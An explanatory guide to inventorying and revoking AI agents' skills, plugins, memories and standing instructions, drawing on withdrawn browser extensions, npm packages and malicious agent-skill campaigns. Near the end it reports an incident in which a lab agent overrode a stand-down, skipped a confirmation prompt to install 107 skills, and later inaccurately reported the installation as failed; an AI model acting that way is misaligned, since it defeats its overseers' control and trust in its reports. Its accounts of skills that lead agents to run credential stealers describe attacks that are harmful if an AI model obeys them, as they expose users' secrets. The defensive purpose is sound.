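# Managing and revoking an AI agent's skills, plugins, memories and standing instructions

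## What an agent accumulates and what it means to remove it

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run programs and contact other services. Each session begins with a fresh context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. Anything that lasts from one session to the next has to be stored outside the model, and the agent's software has to load it or run it again later. A lot of this material accumulates over months of use. People install or type in some of it, and the agent writes much of the rest, often without being asked.

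Here, an *item* is anything an agent keeps between sessions that can change its behaviour. A *skill* is a reusable procedure that the agent can load, usually a folder with a text file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. A *plugin* is an installed package that gives the agent tools, connections to outside services or bundled skills. A *memory* is a record that the agent stores in one session and may retrieve in a later one. A *standing instruction* is a rule or preference that loads in every session, typically from a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Managing these items means listing them, reviewing them, letting them expire, withdrawing any that are wrong or harmful, and checking that the withdrawal took effect. Browser makers and software registries have done similar work for years, but agents make it harder because most items are ordinary prose that the model reads and acts on, and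 because one item can lead the agent to write others.

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. Community registries, services where people publish and install skills, plugins or packages, now hold hundreds of thousands of skills. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows where each kind of item is stored and when it reaches the model. Other products differ in the details.

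### How each kind of item reaches the model

Skills load in stages. Anthropic explains that when a session starts, the agent adds the name and description of every installed skill to the system prompt, the text that sets out the agent's role and rules before the user writes anything. This takes about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If the model judges from a description that a skill suits the task, it reads the full SKILL.md, normally under 5,000 tokens. Reference files load when the model opens them. The agent runs a skill's scripts without reading them and sees only their output. The site for the Agent Skills standard describes the same staged loading for any compatible product.

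A skill that nobody has used since spring still adds a line to the model's context in every session. Li and colleagues point out that hostile wording in that line can take effect once the skill is installed, even if nobody ever invokes it. The agent also can't reliably report what a script did, because the code was never in its context.

A skill's location determines which sessions load it. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* lists seven locations, including a directory that an organisation's administrators control, the user's home folder, a project's repository, and the user's claude.ai account, from which Claude Code downloads skills to each machine. Skills with the same name can exist in several of these, and a personal copy takes precedence over a project copy. If someone deletes the personal copy, the command may still work because it now runs the project's copy. A project can also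 gain skills that nobody installed. Claude Code comes with a skill for checking that a code change works, and if Claude has to work out how to build the project during a check, it saves the steps in the repository as a new skill, which later runs and other agents then follow.

A plugin can have wider effects, because parts of it run as code whether or not the model chooses to use them. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, one package can contain skills, subagents (secondary agents with their own instructions), hooks (commands that run automatically at fixed events, such as the start of a session), servers that connect the agent to outside services, and monitors. The servers start as soon as someone enables the plugin. A monitor runs a shell command outside a sandbox throughout the session and passes each line of output to the model. Anthropic says an installed plugin must be present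 at three layers to work: the settings that list it as enabled, the files on disk, and the session that loaded it. Removing it from one layer can leave it in another.

An agent can acquire memories in more ways. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists four: a user tells the agent to remember something, the agent summarises a conversation, it records something it came across, such as a web page, or another agent shares a record. In local sessions, Claude Code takes notes by default whenever it expects them to be useful later, and it keeps the memories a user asked for in the same store as those it inferred. An index of these memories, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, loads at the start of every conversation, and the model opens the fuller notes when it needs them.

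These notes do not expire. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a retention period, 30 days by default, but not memory files, so a memory can outlast the conversation log that would show where it came from and what went into it.

Anthropic describes both memories and standing instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". This describes the mechanism accurately, but it may lead an administrator to underestimate how much a stored note can influence an agent. Lin and colleagues report an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The claim sometimes appeared in the stored notes with more confidence than the user had expressed, and editing the notes made the agents rely on it less. Xu and colleagues studied deliberate attacks and found that a sufficiently prominent memory could override the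 user's explicit instruction and determine which tools the agent called.

Standing instructions have the widest reach because they load for every task. Claude Code combines the CLAUDE.md files in the working directory and every directory above it with the user's personal file and any file the organisation has deployed. No file overrides another, and if two conflict, the model may follow either. A file can also import others, up to four levels deep, so an instruction may sit in a document that nobody thinks of as containing instructions. The model receives the combined text as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will comply. For rules that must hold every time, Anthropic recommends a hook.

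The kinds overlap. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates skills, which encode how to act, from memories, which record what happened, but a note on how the agent processed last month's invoices does both. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) finds that the research literature uses "skill" for six different things, including stored experience. For someone deciding what to remove, how an item reaches the model matters more than its label.

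### The consent gap

Users approve most skills only once, when they install them. Li and colleagues call the mismatch between what the user agreed to and what the skill can do afterwards the *consent gap*. The user approves the actions declared in the skill's description and header, perhaps after reading the SKILL.md as it stood that day. But the skill can take any action open to the agent (file operations, network calls, starting other programs), and the undeclared actions stay available to it in every later session.

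The approval persists across sessions and covers deletions as well as harmless reads. It attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its content, so anyone who later changes the files inherits it, including someone who has taken over the author's account.

The size of the gap in practice depends on the product. Li and colleagues derive it from the published specification, and they note that the same skill may run inside a sandbox in one environment and with the user's full privileges in another. In Claude Code, the user's permission settings still govern tool calls, but a skill can pre-approve tools for itself through a header field called allowed-tools. Despite its name, the field leaves every other tool callable in Claude Code. The pre-approval lasts only until the user's next message, but Claude Code applies it for a project's skills even in a non-interactive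 run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted.

Claude Code also has the part of the gap that concerns changed content. It watches skill folders and picks up an edited SKILL.md mid-session. Li and colleagues observe that neither its isolation modes nor the header fields tie the approval to a version. Pinning an item means fixing it to one exact reviewed version. This would close this part of the gap for the skill's own files, but not for anything the skill fetches from elsewhere when it runs.

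Memories and standing instructions may never have been approved in the first place. A skill that can write files can add a line to CLAUDE.md, and that line then applies even in sessions that never load the skill. Li and colleagues say this is why removing a malicious skill is not enough.

### An invented example

The company and numbers in this example are invented. The company has 200 agent installations, each with 40 skills, 12 plugins, 1,500 memories and 25 standing instructions. That is 1,577 items per agent and 315,400 in total. One skill, which staff approved long ago, extracts the supplier, amount and bank details from invoices. On day 0, all 200 installations take an update that makes the skill malicious. On day 9, the company finds out and revokes the skill.

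By then the skill has led each agent to store six memories and one standing instruction. One memory might record that a certain supplier has moved to a new bank, and the instruction might tell the agent to prefer the bank details on an invoice to those in the supplier file. Across the company there are 1,200 such memories and 200 such instructions, scattered among about 305,000 in total. They are *descendants* of the skill, meaning that the agents wrote them while the skill was in their context and it may have shaped them. None contains any code, and each could pass for something an employee had said.

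### Eight things people mean by "remove"

The table applies eight forms of removal to the invoice case, each as the only step that anyone takes on day 9.

| Form of removal | What it does | What each agent still has |
|---|---|---|
| Delist | The registry takes the skill down, so that nobody can find or install it there | The installed skill, six memories, one standing instruction |
| Disable | Someone switches the skill off in the settings | The skill's files, six memories, one standing instruction |
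| Uninstall | Someone takes the skill's files out of the installation | Six memories, one standing instruction, and the skill's text in any open session |
| Expire | The skill's permission ends at a set time because nobody renewed it | The skill's files, six memories, one standing instruction |
| Supersede | Someone issues a corrected version that takes precedence | Six memories, one standing instruction, and the old text wherever a copy or session retains it |
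| Delete | Someone erases the six memory files | The skill, one standing instruction, and the memories' text in logs and backups |
| Revoke | The company withdraws the skill's permission to influence the agent, wherever copies of it are | Six memories and one standing instruction, which are separate items and need revoking themselves |
| Roll back | Someone restores the items as they stood before day 0 | The earlier version of the skill, and none of the nine days' legitimate memories |

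Delisting a skill removes it only from the registry. Installed copies are separate files, and the skill format has no mechanism for withdrawing them. Li and colleagues describe a July 2026 campaign in which the hosting platforms removed the malicious entries within twelve hours of notification, but copies remained in mirrors and on users' machines.

Disabling works only if every part of the product checks the same setting. In a forum post titled *Disabled plugin slash commands still appear in Cursor CLI / menu*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained that a plugin's commands remained after it was disabled. Its files also stayed in a cache. This is only one bug report, and the agent had disabled the plugin by editing a settings database directly, because the command-line version had no control for disabling plugins. A supported control might have worked better.

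Uninstalling a skill removes its files but not the text the model has already read. In Claude Code, a loaded SKILL.md stays in the conversation as a message across later turns. It may remain even after a long conversation, because when Claude Code summarises the conversation to free space, it reattaches the latest copy of each recently invoked skill, up to 5,000 tokens each within a shared budget of 25,000. An agent in one long-running session could keep following the invoice skill well after day 9.

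Instructions can still influence an agent after the permission that came with them expires. For example, a skill's allowed-tools field pre-approves tools only until the user's next message, but the skill's instructions remain in the conversation. Invoking the skill again renews the pre-approval.

Superseding leaves the older text in place and relies on the model to follow the newer text. If a skill's text has changed when the agent invokes it again, Claude Code appends the full new text to the conversation and leaves the earlier copy in place. Some memory systems deliberately do something similar through soft revocation, which marks a memory as no longer valid but keeps it in the store.

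Deleting one copy of an item doesn't delete the others. Claude Code saves whatever passes through a tool in plaintext transcripts, so the text of a deleted memory can remain there until the transcript is deleted too. If someone manually deletes the downloaded folder of a skill that comes from a claude.ai account, the next sync restores it because the skill is still on in the account.

To revoke such a skill, the user has to turn it off in the account. Claude Code then removes it from each machine at the next check, about every ten minutes in an active session and every forty in an idle one. A machine that cannot reach claude.ai keeps loading its copy, so revocation is complete only when every such machine has reconnected.

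Rollback is the only step in the table that clears the malicious version, the memories and the standing instruction together, but it also brings back whatever else the earlier state contained. Lin and colleagues note that a restored state can conflict with a later erasure request. Suppose a supplier's employee asked the company on day 4 to erase her details, and it did. Restoring the state from before day 0 puts them back in all 200 agents that had held them. It also restores the earlier, harmless version of the invoice skill with its old approval intact, and if the registry still offers the malicious update, the agents can install it again.

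## Lessons from withdrawn browser extensions, software packages and agent skills

Browser makers and package registries have spent years withdrawing software that turned out to be harmful, and their cases show how far each kind of withdrawal reaches. Four details of each case matter to anyone who may have to do the same for an agent: how the harmful version got in, how long it took someone to notice, who could withdraw it, and what happened to copies already installed.

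### Browser extensions

The Great Suspender was a Chrome extension that saved memory by suspending unused tabs. It had about two million users in June 2020, when its developer, Dean Oemcke, handed it over to an unnamed buyer. In October the new owner released a version through the Chrome Web Store that did not match the public source code and loaded scripts from an outside server. Users reported this within weeks on GitHub, where the code was hosted. Microsoft removed the extension from its Edge store in November. Google waited until 4 February 2021 to remove it from the Chrome Web Store and disable it in users' browsers. People with suspended tabs lost them and had to find the original addresses in their browsing history.

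Cyberhaven, a data-security company, lost control of its Chrome extension for about a day. By the company's account, on 24 December 2024 an employee fell for a phishing email that imitated a Chrome Web Store notice, and authorised an application that let the attacker publish in the company's name. The malicious version went live at 1:32 UTC on 25 December. Cyberhaven's staff detected it at 23:54 and pulled it within an hour. About 400,000 people used the extension, and because Chrome updates extensions automatically, any browser running in those hours could have received the malicious version. Cyberhaven used the same update system to fix the problem, publishing a clean version with a higher number that browsers installed at their next update check. Customers still had to change passwords and access tokens, because the update could not recover data the extension had already sent out.

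The security firm Koi gave the name ShadyPanda to the group behind a much slower operation. Koi reported in December 2025 that five extensions, some available since 2018 or 2019 and with about 300,000 installations in total, had received an update in mid-2024 that made every copy check a server hourly for new code to run. The stores had removed the five shortly before the report, about a year and a half after the update, but Koi warned that installed copies still contained the mechanism for an attack. The headline figure of 4.3 million infected browsers is Koi's own total. Most of it comes from a second set of extensions in Microsoft's Edge store. These collected browsing data, and Microsoft removed them only after the report.

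The Great Suspender and ShadyPanda ended differently because removing an extension from a store and disabling it remotely are separate acts. Removal takes down the listing and the download, but browsers that already have the extension keep running it. To disable extensions remotely, the browser's maker keeps a list of those it considers malware, and each browser fetches the list and switches off any extension whose identifier is on it. Google automatically disables extensions only for malware. Since 2023, when a developer withdraws an extension or Google removes it for breaking another store rule, Chrome has notified users and let them decide whether to keep it. Mozilla has two levels of block for Firefox extensions, and users can override only one of them.

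Disabling an extension remotely depends on every copy having the same identifier and on the browser checking the blocklist and applying it. A disabled extension can no longer read pages, but the attacker keeps any data it has already collected.

### Software packages

A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers download from a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Most packages rely on others, so withdrawing one can affect thousands of projects whose owners have never heard of it.

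In March 2016, after a dispute with npm over the name of another package, Azer Koçulu deleted more than 250 of his packages from the npm registry. One was left-pad, eleven lines of harmless code that add characters to the front of a piece of text. Builds began failing within minutes, hundreds a minute by npm's account. Another programmer published an equivalent package under the same name about ten minutes later, but many projects required exactly version 0.0.3, which was no longer available. npm restored that version from a backup against its author's wishes, and the disruption lasted about two and a half hours. Copies already on people's machines kept working, so the failures affected only those who needed to download the package again.

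Dominic Tarr, who wrote the npm package event-stream, had stopped using it, though it had about two million downloads a week. In 2018 he gave the publishing rights to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. In September the volunteer made it depend on a second package, and on 5 October someone published malicious code in that package, targeting only the Copay bitcoin wallet. A programmer raised the alarm publicly on 20 November, and npm removed the malicious package on 26 November. Tarr could not have removed it himself because he no longer had publishing rights. BitPay, the company behind Copay, had already released versions of its app containing the code, and npm could not remove it from those. BitPay told users to assume that their keys might have leaked, install a new version and move their money to new wallets.

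Shai-Hulud, malware that appeared in September 2025, spread by itself. It stole publishing credentials from a programmer's machine and used them to release infected versions of that programmer's other packages. GitHub, which owns npm, says it first learned of the attack on 14 September, the day the earliest infected packages appeared. It removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the malware. A second wave infected several hundred more packages that November. Removing an infected package from a computer did not undo all the damage, because the malware had already published stolen secrets and added automated workflows to its victims' code repositories. Those workflows are the closest equivalent in these older cases to the memories and standing instruction that the malicious invoice skill left behind.

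After left-pad, npm restricted *unpublishing*, which means deleting a version so that nobody can download it. In the first 72 hours, an author can now unpublish a package only if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and very few downloads. Registries have also developed milder and stricter measures, which the table compares with the browser makers' remote disable.

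| Measure | New installations | Copies already installed | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecate (npm) | Go ahead, with a warning | Keep working | The package's maintainer |
| Yank (PyPI, and crates.io for Rust) | Skip the version, unless a project already names it exactly | Keep working | The maintainer |
| Unpublish (npm) | Fail | Keep working until something has to download them again | The maintainer, within limits, or the registry |
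| Quarantine (PyPI) | Fail while staff investigate, and the owner cannot change the project | Keep working | The registry's staff |
| Remote disable (browsers) | The browser refuses to run the extension | The browser switches them off | The browser's maker |

Registries use these terms differently. On RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, a yank deletes the file, so it is equivalent to unpublishing. On PyPI, *yanking* addresses the left-pad problem by steering new users away from a bad version without breaking projects that already depend on it. *Quarantine* lets staff hide a suspicious project at once and restore it if the report was mistaken. PyPI's staff quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and released one. No package registry in the table can switch off a copy that is already installed.

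### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent whose users install skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. Attackers uploaded skills that posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, with setup instructions that told users to install a helper program that was actually malware. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first upload to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu. Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February, five days after the first upload, and a GitHub advisory on 3 February announced that the skills had been removed manually.

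Published counts of malicious skills differ mostly because they cover different sets of skills. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then listed on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (about 12%), of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. Antiy's count of 1,184 covers ClawHub's whole upload history up to 5 February, including skills the marketplace had already removed. It has no matching total, so it can't be converted into a percentage. Dividing it by Koi's 2,857 gives 41%, and dividing it by the 3,498 skills that remained after the clean-up gives 34%, but both results are meaningless because many of the 1,184 were never among the skills in the denominator.

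Uploads also continued between the two counts. On 2 February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) had identified 314 malicious skills from hightower6eu and said the number was still growing. By 5 February, Antiy had counted 677 from the same account. That account and one other supplied 1,067 of the 1,184 skills in Antiy's total, which therefore largely reflects how fast two publishers could upload. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills published from 27 to 29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February, the same 386 that Antiy assigns to a single day. On 16 February, Koi raised its figure to 824, in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi's figure is still lower than Antiy's, presumably because Koi added up what its scans of the listings had found and not the full upload history.

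Snyk (2026), another security company, reported far fewer malicious skills, 76 among 3,984, each confirmed by a person. It counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted a skill again if someone republished it under a new name or account. The title of Snyk's article wrongly refers to 1,467 malicious payloads. According to the article itself, 1,467 is the number of skills with a security flaw of any kind, including carelessly stored passwords.

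Most of these counts come from companies that sell protection against the malware they are counting. But several of the companies traced the malware to the same server address, which is better evidence of one coordinated campaign than any of the totals.

ClawHub quickly removed the listing for one malicious skill, but its publisher remained active. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill called clawhub, which posed as the marketplace's own command-line tool and had 7,743 downloads when a Snyk researcher spotted it on 2 February. ClawHub removed it on 3 February. Later that day, a colleague of the researcher found it back under the name clawdhub1, and it had nearly 100 installations by the time Snyk published its warning on 4 February. On 5 February, Snyk listed two more skills from the same publisher, an account called zaycv, as available. The same day, Antiy found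 60 malicious skills from another account, with a total of 14,285 downloads.

Nobody could recall the installed copies. Koi offered a tool that OpenClaw users could run to check what they had installed. Antiy told users to delete the skills and change every password and token connected to OpenClaw. Snyk also advised them to check the agent's memory files for changes they had not made.

ClawHub then began screening skills before people could download them. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked. Another firm, JFrog, had publicly disclosed one of them in March, but it was still available in mid-May. Two others had appeared only on 17 May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and this time it also banned the accounts. The total number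 of malicious skills is unknown, because these five are only the ones that one team found and reported.

Unit 42 reports that, in the earlier wave, some of the malicious skills that posed as automatic updaters set up scheduled jobs on the user's computer. These jobs kept contacting the attackers' server after the user had removed the skill.

### Skills that turned harmful after installation

The ClawHub skills were malicious when people installed them. In July 2026 an attacker tried something closer to the ShadyPanda approach, but much faster. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's genuine skills, which were listed on skills.sh, a skill registry run by Vercel, by 5 July. People began installing them while they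 were still clean. On 11 July, when the skills were eighth on the registry's trending list, the attacker added setup instructions for the agent to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys.

Zenity's researchers found them late on 1 August, three weeks after the change. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and the code within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. The same attacker had published two ordinary packages on PyPI, on 13 and 20 July. Other researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second in under one.

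What happened to the installed copies is less well documented than later accounts suggest. Li and colleagues state as fact that copies survived the takedown, but Zenity Labs write only that copied instructions *may* remain in other repositories, on aggregator sites and on users' machines, and they report no search for them. Li and colleagues are still very probably right, because neither company's removal affected users' computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* advised that people who had installed the skills would have to delete them by hand.

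In the other well-known case that summer, a skill turned harmful without any change to its files. AIR, a security firm, built a skill in June 2026, supposedly for making landing pages with a Google design tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR got it accepted into a popular skill collection on GitHub and advertised it on Instagram. The skill's files instructed agents to follow the setup steps on a web page that AIR controlled. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR rewrote the page so that agents would download and run a script, which emailed the user's address to AIR and did nothing else.

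AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. No outsider has confirmed the number, and AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace when it published the figure. How the skill got in is easier to check, because the submission, the review and the skill file are still visible on GitHub. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) uses them to retrace the events and marks which parts only AIR has reported. The case provides no detection time, because AIR ended the test by announcing it. The skill collection's maintainers could have removed the skill at any point, but only AIR could take down the page that did the harm, and an agent with an installed copy would have kept reading that page.

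Many skills are open to the same change. Li and colleagues cite AIR's scan of 142,836 published skills, in which 17,822 relied on outside instructions that AIR considered untrustworthy. AIR also reports that 925 skills are hijackable or already hijacked. That figure includes skills that nobody has taken over, so it doesn't show how many attacks have taken place.

A skill can become a risk even when its author has changed nothing. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a finding by the company Manifold Security that some web addresses programmers use as stand-ins in examples now lead to scam sites. These addresses appear in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. In most cases, it is enough to correct the address rather than withdraw the skill. But a registry that checks only for changes to a skill's own files would miss the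 problem.

### What an installation counter measures

The most often repeated figure for the Paperclip skills, 1.7 million installations, is the sum of the counters displayed for a whole family of skills. Vercel's counters record installations, not separate users, and the total includes installations from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. Zenity, which first published the figure, describes it more carefully than Li and colleagues, who give it as the number of times people installed "a malicious Skill", or TechRadar, which called the installations downloads in its headline.

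The sum of roughly 1.7 million installations probably counts many people several times. Zenity saw six skills from the family on the trending list, kept in one repository and referring to one another, and several of their counters stood close to 300,000. If people usually installed the six together, there were around 300,000 installations of the set. This is an estimate from the displayed numbers, and Zenity does not make it. The number of people affected would be lower still if the counter also records repeat installations by automated build machines, which often start from scratch for each job. npm says its download counts include build servers and mirrors as well as people.

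An installation also doesn't mean that the harmful part ran. An agent with the Paperclip skills would encounter the malicious instructions only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Zenity advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran on it, and otherwise treating the installation as an exposure to investigate. AIR's figure of 26,000, by contrast, comes from scripts that ran and reported back. If AIR counted honestly, its figure is closer to a count of affected agents than any in the Paperclip case, though it is much smaller and nobody else can check it.

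Download counts can also be false. Li and colleagues report that the security firm Mitiga saw automated accounts download malicious skills in bulk and leave favourable reviews, and that one malicious skill reached the top of its category on ClawHub before anyone exposed it. A popular malicious skill may therefore have harmed fewer people than its download count suggests, and some of them may have chosen it because of that count.

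To decide whether it has a problem, a company needs to know which of its agents have the skill, which version they have, and whether the harmful part ran. These totals help very little with that. A registry's counter usually goes up when someone installs a skill and doesn't go down when they remove it, so it also can't show whether a clean-up is working.

### What carries over to text-based skills

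Delisting a malicious skill, like delisting an extension or a package, does not remove copies that are already installed. After a registry announces the removal, an organisation that uses the skill still has to do all of its own cleanup.

The older cases also show that an item's good record offers little protection once control of the item can change. The Great Suspender's developer sold it, event-stream's author gave it away, and Cyberhaven lost its publishing access to a phishing email. The Paperclip attacker built a reputation with someone else's clean skills, without needing to take over an existing item. Agent users are at least as exposed as extension and package users because of the consent gap, which pinning and delayed updates only partly close.

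Withdrawing only the item is often not enough. ClawHub removed one listing and the same skill was back within a day, so a takedown should also cover the publisher's account and other uploads. It should also prevent reuse of the name. When npm removes a malicious package, it normally leaves an empty placeholder so that nobody else can publish under that name. This may matter even more for skills, because they refer to other skills and packages in ordinary sentences that no tool tracks. Li and colleagues describe skills with instructions for agents to run packages that did not exist, and attackers who then registered the missing names. An attacker could do the same with the name of a deleted skill that another skill still mentions.

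After an extension, package or skill is removed, users still have to clean up what it did. BitPay's customers had to move their money, Shai-Hulud's victims had to find workflows they hadn't written, and some ClawHub users had to remove scheduled jobs. For an agent, the clean-up also includes its memories and standing instructions.

Remote disabling works less well for agent skills than for browser extensions. If the invoice skill from the earlier example had been a Chrome extension, Google could have switched it off in all 200 installations by adding one identifier to a list. A skill has no such identifier. Several dozen products can run it, and a user can rename its folder or paste its text into a CLAUDE.md file, where the model will follow it just as readily. A blocklist could recognise exact copies by a digital fingerprint of the file, but changing a single word changes the fingerprint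 and leaves the instruction intact. Where one company controls both the distribution and the agent, as Anthropic does for skills that sync from a claude.ai account, it can do something close to remote disabling, but only for copies distributed that way.

Yanking works because an installer checks the registry each time it chooses a version, and because projects record the exact versions they use. Most skills don't have these mechanisms. Someone who copies a skill folder into a project chooses a version once and may never contact the registry again. Deprecation has the same weakness, since the warning appears only during installation.

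Deleting a package that others rely on, as happened with left-pad, causes errors within minutes, and people complain. But if someone deletes a skill that other skills rely on, the agent may well attempt the task anyway with its remaining instructions and produce a plausible result by a different method. A mistaken withdrawal could therefore go unnoticed for a long time. This is a reason to prefer something like PyPI's quarantine, which staff can reverse, when the evidence against a skill is still weak.

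Detection times are the hardest finding to apply from packages to skills, because the comparison rests on so few cases. Researchers spotted each of the Paperclip attacker's packages on PyPI in under two hours, but the malicious skills were on skills.sh for three weeks before Zenity found them. This may be partly because malicious written instructions are harder to recognise than malicious code, since a reviewer has to know what the skill is supposed to do. But PyPI also has years of practice and a network of volunteers and companies who watch new uploads, and skill registries could acquire both. Until they do, an organisation that relies on a registry to warn it about a malicious skill should expect to have been running the skill for weeks by then.

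## Making an inventory

An organisation can't revoke an item it doesn't know it has. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, most security teams don't know which agent skills their staff use, because the skills install silently into a folder on each developer's computer and no central register records them. The *Agentic Skills Top 10*, a list of risks from the non-profit software-security foundation OWASP, includes lack of governance and recommends an inventory as part of the remedy.

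Making an inventory takes four steps: searching every place where items can be stored, comparing the result with the agent's own index, assigning each item an owner, and recording each item in a standard form.

### Searching for items

The search has to cover every machine that runs the agent and every online account that supplies it with items.

| Place | What may be there | Example |
|---|---|---|
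| User, project and organisation folders | Skills and hooks | Claude Code's seven skill locations |
| Plugin caches | Files of plugins, including disabled ones | The files that stayed in Cursor's cache |
| Memory stores | Notes, daily logs and the search databases built from them | OpenClaw's memory folder and its separate database |
| Instruction files | Rules, user profiles and any documents they import | CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md |
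| Scheduled tasks | Jobs that start the agent or contact a server | The jobs that some ClawHub skills left behind |
| Granted credentials | Passwords, tokens and connections to outside services | An access token that a plugin asked for during setup |
| Online accounts | Items that sync to each machine | Skills switched on in a claude.ai account |

Scheduled tasks and credentials belong in the record of the item that needed them, rather than in entries of their own, because they can outlast that item.

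*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, shows that one product can keep its files in many different places. OpenClaw stores daily memory logs as text in the workspace, but stores the embeddings (numerical versions of text used for searching) in a database elsewhere. Older copies of its settings are kept beside the current ones. OpenClaw writes some logs to a temporary folder, so an investigator should copy those first.

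Instruction files are easy to miss in large projects. *Memorix* (2026) describes rule files in subdirectories that take effect only when the agent opens something in the same part of the project. Someone who starts the agent in the top folder and looks at what it has loaded won't see them. An inventory therefore has to cover the whole directory tree and follow every import.

Searching by content also helps. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao et al., 2026) distinguishes three places where an agent can save the same claim and carry it between sessions: a user profile, a memory file and a reusable skill. An administrator who finds a false claim in one of them should look for it in the other two.

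Ordinary file tools are better for this than asking the agent. The agent can list only what its software shows it, and its account of its own actions can be wrong, as in the following case.

### Comparing the disk with the agent's index

Many agents keep an index file that lists the skills they have installed. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent overwrote its own index and the first clean-up missed the change.

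A research lab at the University of Cincinnati ran six agents. The main one used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could run any command available to its user account, and had 17 skills for tasks such as searching medical literature and drafting emails. A second agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. No software enforced a policy on installations, and the main agent had instructions both to ask first when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking.

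The head of the lab asked both agents about a command-line tool for Google's office software. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined its security or shown a need for it, and the head of the lab agreed to wait. The reviewing agent then told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social-media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked the main agent for its insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the answer to the lab's technical problems. The head of the lab replied "continué", meaning "keep talking", and the agent treated this as approval to install it.

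The agent's first command stopped at a confirmation prompt. The agent ran it again with an option that skipped the prompt, which installed 107 skills and overwrote the index file, skills-lock.json. It then installed the tool's main program for the whole machine and tried to add more software with administrator rights, which the system refused. The head of the lab noticed twelve minutes after forwarding the thread and told the agent to stop.

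About 18 hours after the incident, the main agent reported that the installation had failed because a program was missing. The reviewing agent checked the machine-wide packages, found the new program and removed it. The lab also added a strict rule about system changes to the main agent's standing instructions. But this first clean-up didn't cover the skills folder or the index. A fuller review three days after the incident found the damage to both.

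| | Before | After the installation | After the first clean-up | After the full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill folders on disk | 17 | 124 | 124 | 17 |
| Original skills in the index | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Unauthorised skills in the index | 0 | 107 | 107 | 0 |
| Unauthorised machine-wide program | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |

Comparing the disk with the index would have exposed the problem on the first day, but the index listed all 107 unauthorised skills, and the 17 folders missing from it were the lab's own. An administrator who deleted every unlisted folder would have destroyed the legitimate skills and kept the unauthorised ones. Checking both against the last approved inventory, stored where the agent can't write to it, would have prevented this mistake by showing that the 107 skills had been added to the approved 17.

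This is one incident in an unusually permissive system. Cuadros built the system, took part in the incident and analysed it afterwards. The counts are still good evidence, because they come from logs and file comparisons. Cuadros and Maiga show that the software could have loaded the 107 skills, but not that any of them influenced the agent's work during the three days.

### What to record

Each item needs an owner, a person or staffed role that can say whether anyone still needs it. The person who installed it is the obvious first choice, but they may have changed jobs. For memories and instructions that the agent wrote itself, the owner can be whoever the agent works for. If nobody will own an item, that is a good reason to review it.

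The table sets out a minimum record. Each field is there because somebody will need it for a later decision.

| Field | What to enter | The decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique label that survives renaming | Which copies and log entries concern this item |
| Kind | Skill, plugin, memory or standing instruction | Which removal procedure to follow |
| Source | The publisher and registry, or the session and material from which the agent wrote it | Whether a warning about a publisher or web page applies |
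| Version and content hash | The version number and a digital fingerprint of the files | Whether this is the text that someone reviewed |
| Approver and reason | Who accepted it, when, and for what purpose | Whether the approval still holds |
| Owner | Who is responsible for it now | Whom to ask about renewing or removing it |
| Scope | The agents, users and projects it affects, and the places that hold copies | Where to revoke it and test the removal |
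| Permissions | The tools, credentials and scheduled tasks it can use | How urgently to review it, and what damage to look for |
| Last use | When the agent last acted on it or retrieved it | Whether to renew it |
| Parent items | The earlier items that may have shaped it | What else to check when a parent turns out to be harmful |
| Review date | When someone must next look at it | What to review this week |
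| Expiry date | When its permission ends without renewal | When to switch it off |

A skill's content hash should cover every file in its folder, since an attacker could change a script without changing SKILL.md. The hash can't cover a web page that the skill tells the agent to read, so the source field should list the page's address. If the page changes, somebody can then find every skill that depends on it.

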